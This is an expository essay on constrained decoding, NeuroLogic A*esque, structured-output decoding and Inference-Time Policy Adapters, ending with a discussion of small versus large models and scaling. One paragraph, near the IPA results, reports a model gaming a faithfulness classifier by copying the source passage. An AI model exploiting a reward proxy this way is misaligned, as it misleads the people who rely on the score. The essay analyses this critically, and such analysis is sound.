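
$$f = \log p(y_{\le t} \mid x) + \lambda_1 \max_a \frac{|\hat a|}{|a|} + \lambda_2 \max_a \max_{t' \in [t,\,t+\ell]} \log p(y_{t':t'+|a|} = a \mid x, y_{<t'})$$

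The first two terms are NeuroLogic's score, now with the log-probability of the whole text so far. The third is based on the highest probability that a missing phrase reaches at any point in the lookahead. If "winter" leads to "when the ground is covered in", the model will give "snow" a high probability at that point, which raises the score for "winter" even if "snow" doesn't appear in the lookahead.

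Lu and colleagues tried four kinds of lookahead. Greedy lookahead takes the most probable token at each step, and soft lookahead feeds the model a weighted blend of tokens, much like DeLorean's soft draft. Beam lookahead explores several probable continuations, and sampling lookahead draws continuations at random. The choice made little difference to quality, and greedy was the fastest. Looking further ahead helped up to about 5 to 7 tokens, then made the results worse, probably because the model's predictions become unreliable.

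A\* search guarantees the best path if its estimate never overstates the remaining cost and it never discards a path that could still be the best. A\*esque meets neither condition. It keeps only $k$ texts at each step, and its short lookahead can overstate the remaining cost when a required word would fit naturally ten tokens later.

Lookahead also takes a lot of computation, since looking five tokens ahead requires five more model steps for each candidate. With off-the-shelf GPT-2, Lu and colleagues therefore tried only greedy lookahead. Papay and Klinger use a faster estimate, based on how rare the missing words are in general. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on CommonGen, it removed most of grid beam search's bias towards common words and found more probable sentences. Computing the estimate took less than a second of the roughly 208 seconds per sentence.

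On CommonGen, A\*esque barely changed coverage but produced better sentences. Given *cut*, *piece*, *use* and *wood*, NeuroLogic generated "Piece of wood used for cutting", while A\*esque's sentence described a man cutting a piece of wood with a circular saw. Crowdworkers rated 100 outputs per method on a three-point scale. Off-the-shelf GPT-2 with A\*esque scored 2.70 overall, compared with 2.60 for the best supervised version.

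This is better evidence for Choi's case than DeLorean's results, because the supervised model also used A\*esque. Still, a gap of 0.10 on 100 sentences is small, and the comparison is about supervision, not size. Fine-tuning probably had little to add because the decoder already enforces the word list.

The gain was larger when off-the-shelf GPT-2 had to write a question containing given keywords, such as *Nevada*, *desert* and *border*. The output also had to begin like a question. Coverage rose from 90.6% with NeuroLogic to 100% with A\*esque, and the overall rating rose from 2.51 to 2.76. In another task, GPT-2 turned tables of facts into text. A\*esque scored 6.4 BLEU points higher than beam search when GPT-2 was fine-tuned on 0.1% of the training examples, but only 2.3 points higher when it was fine-tuned on 5%.

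### Is coverage the right target?

COLD can also handle required words by rewarding them in its energy function. Qin and colleagues compared it with NeuroLogic on CommonGen's word sets under a stricter rule that accepted only the exact word, so "wrote" didn't count for "write". COLD covered 94.5% of the words and NeuroLogic 91.0%, but people rated COLD's fluency at 2.07 out of 3 and NeuroLogic's at 2.53. COLD's perplexity was also almost twice NeuroLogic's. NeuroLogic's output looks preferable for most purposes, though some uses might justify accepting less fluent text for 3.5 more points of coverage.

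Coverage alone is a poor guide to quality. Given *ball*, *dog*, *mouth* and *run*, grid beam search produced "A dog is run over by a ball and mouth agape", which contains every word but makes no sense. The human ratings of A\*esque partly address this problem, since crowdworkers also judged whether the scene was plausible. *CLEAR* (2025) raises the same concern about a version of CommonGen with 20 to 30 words per set. Several methods based on GPT-4o covered 96% to 99% of those words, so the researchers also had GPT-4o grade the sentences.

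Newer decoders have closed the remaining gap in coverage. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (2025), GPT-2 large met the constraints in every CommonGen test item, compared with 98.8% for A\*esque, and its BLEU-4 was higher (32.1 against 28.2). GPT-2 doesn't provide the probability that the missing words will appear later, so the method pairs it with a simpler model of its continuations, for which that probability can be calculated exactly. *ABS* (2025) also reports 100% coverage with GPT-2 large, using beam search guided by an automaton that tracks which requirements remain.

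Large models can now do much of the work of including required words from a plain instruction. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, asked 36 models to use four words in a given order. When order was ignored, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 98.9% on coverage, GPT-4o 96.7% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 72.1%. When order counted, they scored 74.4%, 53.3% and 23.4%. The paper defines coverage as the average share of words present, but its numbers are consistent only if coverage is the share of sentences with all four words. That is stricter than the NeuroLogic measure, so the smaller Llama isn't as far behind GPT-2 with NeuroLogic as it seems. These models are from 2024, and the best models of 2026 would probably make few mistakes on the unordered task.

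### From required words to required formats

Constrained decoding is now mostly a tool for producing structured output, which is text in a format that other software can read, such as JSON. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the usual method. A parser tracks the output as it grows, and the decoder masks every token that would make a valid ending impossible. The main complication is that one of the language model's tokens can contain several of the format's symbols or only part of one. The method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) runs almost as fast as unconstrained decoding, so speed is no longer much of an obstacle.

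A more serious objection is that masking distorts the model's distribution. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a grammar that allows 17 strings, 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. If the model gives all five-digit binary strings equal probability, each valid one should have a probability of 1/17. But both 0 and 1 are valid first digits, so masking leaves each with a probability of 1/2. After a 0, only 00000 is possible, so the decoder produces that string half the time.

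Özgü and colleagues correct for this with a small model that estimates, from the parser's state, how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. On average, it brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did, and it took at most 25% longer.

NeuroLogic searches for one good text rather than sampling from a distribution, so the objection doesn't apply to it directly. But it runs a similar risk of committing to an opening that the remaining required words don't fit. A\*esque's lookahead reduces that risk.

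Nguyen, Silva and colleagues offer a defence of masking in *Constrained Decoding* (2026). Let $Z_t$ be the share of probability on allowed tokens at step $t$. If the correct answer $Y^*$ is itself allowed, masking changes its probability to

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^*)$$

No $Z_t$ is greater than 1, so masking can't make the correct answer less likely. This holds in the binary example, where 00000 gains far more than its share of probability, rising from 1/32 to 1/2, while each of the other valid strings stays at 1/32.

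The proof assumes the same prompt and the same prior reasoning in both cases, and it counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. It therefore doesn't cover cases where the format interferes with the reasoning itself. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effects of requesting and enforcing a format separately, using six open models on maths, science and logic problems. Requesting a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely first and reformat afterwards recovered most of the loss. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format.

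*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in three models, where enforcement caused most of the drop in score. Enforcement lowered the score by only 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B but by 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, so it makes sense to test a format on the intended model before enforcing it.

Newer work on structured output also compares model sizes, as NeuroLogic did. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Constrained decoding made all their output valid and raised the content accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama from 0.771 to 0.986. A 3-billion-parameter Llama scored only 0.777 without constraints, but reached 0.991 with the same decoder. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) also found that constraints that matched the task well helped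 a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one.

Constraints may also hurt small models more. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a rigid format can take up much of the capacity that a model with under 3 billion parameters needs to work out the answer. Valid output can also lack meaningful content. In one of Chavan's tasks, the small Llama made both required function calls, but one of them sent an email whose body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

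Larger models have a milder form of the same problem. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models. All of them produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. In a smaller test with three of the models, enforcing the format changed value accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 points.

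## Can a small model steer or match a much larger one?

NeuroLogic needs a requirement written as a formula about words, and COLD needs it written as a function with gradients. Many things people want from a language model, such as inoffensive text, are hard to write in either form, but a classifier can score finished text for them. In *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023), again with Choi as senior author, used such scores to train a small model that steers a large one.

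The large model, called the base, stays frozen. The small one, the adapter, has the same vocabulary and reads the same text. At each step, IPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give each token, then divides by the total $Z$ so that the results add up to 1:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\; p_{\text{adapter}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Suppose there are only three possible next tokens. The base gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the adapter gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The products are 0.06, 0.18 and 0.03, which sum to 0.27. Dividing each product by that total gives about 0.22, 0.67 and 0.11, so the second token is now the most likely.

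Averaging the two models' probabilities would have given 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, doubling the base model's probability for the third token. Multiplying them usually keeps a token unlikely if either model gives it a probability near zero. This helps keep the text fluent, but it also makes it hard for the adapter to introduce a word that the base model rates as very unlikely.

### Training the adapter

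IPA trains the adapter with reinforcement learning. The combined model writes texts, a reward function scores them, and the learning algorithm changes the adapter's parameters to make high-scoring texts more likely. The reward can come from a program or a web service, since IPA needs only the score, not gradients. Lu and colleagues mainly used the Quark algorithm, but two others, PPO and NLPO, worked about as well on the one task where they tried them.

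Running GPT-3 throughout training would have cost too much, so Lu and colleagues trained the adapter with a smaller model instead. Depending on the experiment, this was either ordinary GPT-2 or a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned on GPT-3's outputs to imitate it. They then attached the finished adapter to GPT-3.

IPA counts as an inference-time method because the base model never changes, but it needs a reward function and a new training run for each new goal, whereas NeuroLogic can take a new word list without any training. IPA's results therefore combine gains from training and from its decoding method.

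IPA generates text quickly. With GPT-2 large as the base model, it took 0.08 seconds per sentence, compared with 0.03 for ordinary sampling and 23.7 for PPLM, an earlier gradient-based method.

### Steering GPT-3

The toxicity test used prompts that tend to provoke offensive continuations. Each system generated 25 continuations per prompt, and Google's Perspective service scored the toxicity of each from 0 to 1. The main measure is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. "GPT-3" here means text-davinci-003, a version OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions.

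| System | Average worst score | Chance of at least one toxic text in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 52.0% |
| GPT-2 large, fine-tuned with Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 large with IPA | 0.138 | 3.1% |
| GPT-3 | 0.275 | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, adapter trained with GPT-2 | 0.150 | 5.6% |
| GPT-3, adapter trained with the GPT-3 imitation | 0.101 | 2.8% |

An adapter trained to steer only GPT-2 also worked on GPT-3. A much smaller adapter, about a thousandth of GPT-3's size, did nearly as well. Giving GPT-3 ten examples in the prompt lowered its score to 0.208.

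In 100 comparisons, human judges also found text from GPT-3 with its best adapter less toxic more often than plain GPT-3's (18% versus 5%), but most of the time they saw no difference.

The second test was a harder version of CommonGen, in which a sentence counts only if it contains all the given words in the given order. The reward was this coverage score multiplied by a classifier's score for fluency. People also rated 100 sentences per system, on a scale that goes up to 3:

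| System | All words in order | Overall human rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 37.0% | 2.60 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written sentences | 72.9% | 2.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.2% | 2.90 |
| GPT-4 | 84.8% | 2.96 |
| GPT-3 with IPA | 88.5% | 2.88 |

Adapted GPT-3 followed the rule more often than GPT-4 did, but people slightly preferred GPT-4's sentences. The supervised GPT-3 looks like a weak baseline, since people rated it below GPT-3 without fine-tuning. IPA also raised coverage for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA from 28.7% to 81.5%, but the adapter had 7 billion parameters, more than half as many as the base model.

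Lu and colleagues present IPA as cheaper than fine-tuning. For the keyword task, fine-tuning GPT-3 cost $156.82, while the GPT-3 outputs for the imitation model cost $28.59. The second figure excludes training on their own machines, which took about 3,000 GPU hours for the whole paper. If the keyword task used a fifth of those hours, at an assumed 50 cents each, that training cost $300, about twice as much as fine-tuning GPT-3. The saving is more convincing if one adapter can serve several base models.

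It is also unclear how Lu and colleagues combined the adapter with GPT-3. The formula needs the base model's probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the paper acknowledges that this rules out GPT-4, which gave users only the finished text. They reached GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which returned log-probabilities for at most five leading candidates per step. If they used only those five, the adapter could reorder those candidates but couldn't add a keyword ranked lower. The API also let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, and adding the adapter's log-probabilities this way has the same effect as multiplying the two models' probabilities. The paper mentions neither method, which makes the GPT-3 results hard to repeat.

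### Did GPT-2 beat GPT-3?

According to the abstract, GPT-2 with IPA "can outperform GPT-3". Its text was less toxic, scoring 0.138 against GPT-3's 0.275. But the adapter had been trained on scores from Perspective, the same tool used to measure toxicity in the evaluation, and GPT-3 had not. GPT-2 fine-tuned with Quark also beat GPT-3, so training against the scorer was enough to win, though combining two models improved the score further. The adapter was also as large as the model it steered. It was a second copy of GPT-2 large, which doubled the number of parameters in use. When GPT-3 was given its own adapter, it scored better than GPT-2 with IPA.

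GPT-2 also beat GPT-3 at continuing news articles from their first 32 words. The reward combined variety of wording, coherence, and the score of a detector trained to tell human text from machine text. On MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing, the largest GPT-2 with IPA scored 84.2, compared with 63.7 for plain GPT-3 and 73.2 for GPT-3 with its best adapter. This result is the better evidence that a small model can outperform a much larger one, because MAUVE was not part of the reward.

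With coherence as the only reward, adapted GPT-2's MAUVE score was 68.3, so most of its lead over GPT-3 came from learning to satisfy the detector. Plain GPT-3 still scored higher on coherence, 56.2 to 51.8. Human judges compared IPA only with other ways of decoding from the same base model, so the evaluation doesn't show whether readers prefer adapted GPT-2 to GPT-3.

Human raters compared a small adapted model with ChatGPT on replies to unsafe messages. The small model was BlenderBot, a 3-billion-parameter chatbot, with a 1-billion-parameter adapter. It scored 1.57 for safety and 2.75 for coherence, close to ChatGPT's 1.60 and 2.68. However, the rating instructions gave "I am a language model, I do not have feelings" as an example of an incoherent reply, which counted against ChatGPT because it often refused in similar stock phrases.

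Using the reward as the metric does little harm when the reward is the goal. A program can check whether five words appear in order, and a model can't raise that score without following the rule. A classifier, however, only approximates what people want, and a model can learn to exploit its errors. In another of the paper's tasks, BlenderBot had to base its replies on a given passage. With a faithfulness classifier as the only reward, IPA raised that classifier's score from 10.3 to 85.3, but many of the replies were exact copies of the passage. Lu and colleagues fixed this by also rewarding coherence and engagingness, which they reported as results too. The faithfulness score was then 76.6.

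### Small models since 2024

Later methods from outside Choi's group also beat larger models at following rules. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced one of them, Ctrl-G, which pairs a language model with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that helps it meet constraints. When the task was to insert or continue text under logical constraints, a 7-billion-parameter model with Ctrl-G achieved a satisfaction rate more than 30% higher than GPT-4's in human evaluation. This is stronger support for small models than IPA's toxicity scores, though the task still centres on the constraints that Ctrl-G enforces.

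On open-ended instructions, the gains close less of the gap between small and large models. *Reinforcement Learning in Inference Time* (2025) describes an algorithm that repeatedly learns to estimate how promising a partial answer is and uses the estimates to guide a search. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, it raised the rate at which an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat GPT-4's answers from 30.7% to 43.8% without changing Llama's parameters. GPT-4 still won more often than not, without using the search.

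Choi has since moved to Stanford and NVIDIA, and her claim has narrowed. In 2022 she said that smaller models could have an edge. In a workshop talk, *The Art of Artificial Reasoning for Small Language Models* (Choi, 2025), she spoke of "closing the gap against the larger counterparts in specific domains". Her method has also shifted to training, as the talk was about when reinforcement learning produces better reasoning in small models.

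Choi has continued her wider criticism of scale. In a preview of its 2025 keynotes, NeurIPS (2025) quoted her as saying that the best models still show "jagged intelligence", meaning they are strong on some tasks and weak on others, and that current scaling may have limits. One attendee's notes on the keynote, *Invited Talk*, summarise her position as a shift from brute-force scaling to smarter scaling, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of data. She suggested learning more from limited data, generating artificial data, and reasoning beyond what the training data contains. Another attendee's notes, *NeurIPS 2025*, list democratising AI "by transcending scaling laws" among her closing themes. According to the University of Toronto's *Yejin Choi explored AI reasoning to a full house*, she discussed the limits of adding more data and computing power again in an April 2026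 lecture.

Some papers found that reinforcement learning makes a model's first answer more likely to be right, but can lower the chance that at least one of many answers is right. This finding is disputed. If it holds, this training works partly by making the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Drawing many answers and choosing well among them might then recover some of the same gain without training, if there is a way to recognise the right one.

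Small models have also improved a great deal through distillation, which has little to do with decoding. Developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, so the large model has to be built first. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses an estimate that algorithms make a given level of performance about three times cheaper to run each year. The essay accepts this figure for efficiency at inference, but attributes most of it to distillation. IPA also relied on distillation when it used a GPT-2 model trained to imitate GPT-3.

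### What the largest models gain

Inference-time computation also helps large models, most clearly reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. In her 2025 abstract, Choi credits OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 with making inference-time computation a new way to scale.

Recent disclosures by the leading companies give a rough idea of how much these models gained. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published them in response to similar figures from OpenAI's chief scientist. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points to GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

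Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives further examples from Kaplan's article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. o3 outscored GPT-4.5, which scored 137, despite having weaker pretraining and a worse loss. Small differences in the index results are unreliable because the tests used different configurations.

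Lorica attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning during training. But o3 also uses more computation per answer than GPT-4o, and its training taught it to use that computation. The 22-point difference doesn't show how much each contributed. Finding out would require varying how long the same trained model reasons.

Timing gives only weak evidence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but also with leading companies' growing use of reinforcement learning.

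Kaplan's account supports the idea that algorithms matter. Radar Digital reports that he credits rapid algorithmic progress for keeping most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, below $10^{26}$ training operations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that such progress makes training about six times as efficient each year. Both concern the computation needed to train a model, so neither shows that a better decoder can make up for a smaller model. Training with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations also doesn't make Claude a small model in Choi's sense, since that limit is still hundreds of times what GPT-3 needed.

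The leading companies haven't responded to better algorithms by buying less computing power. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.
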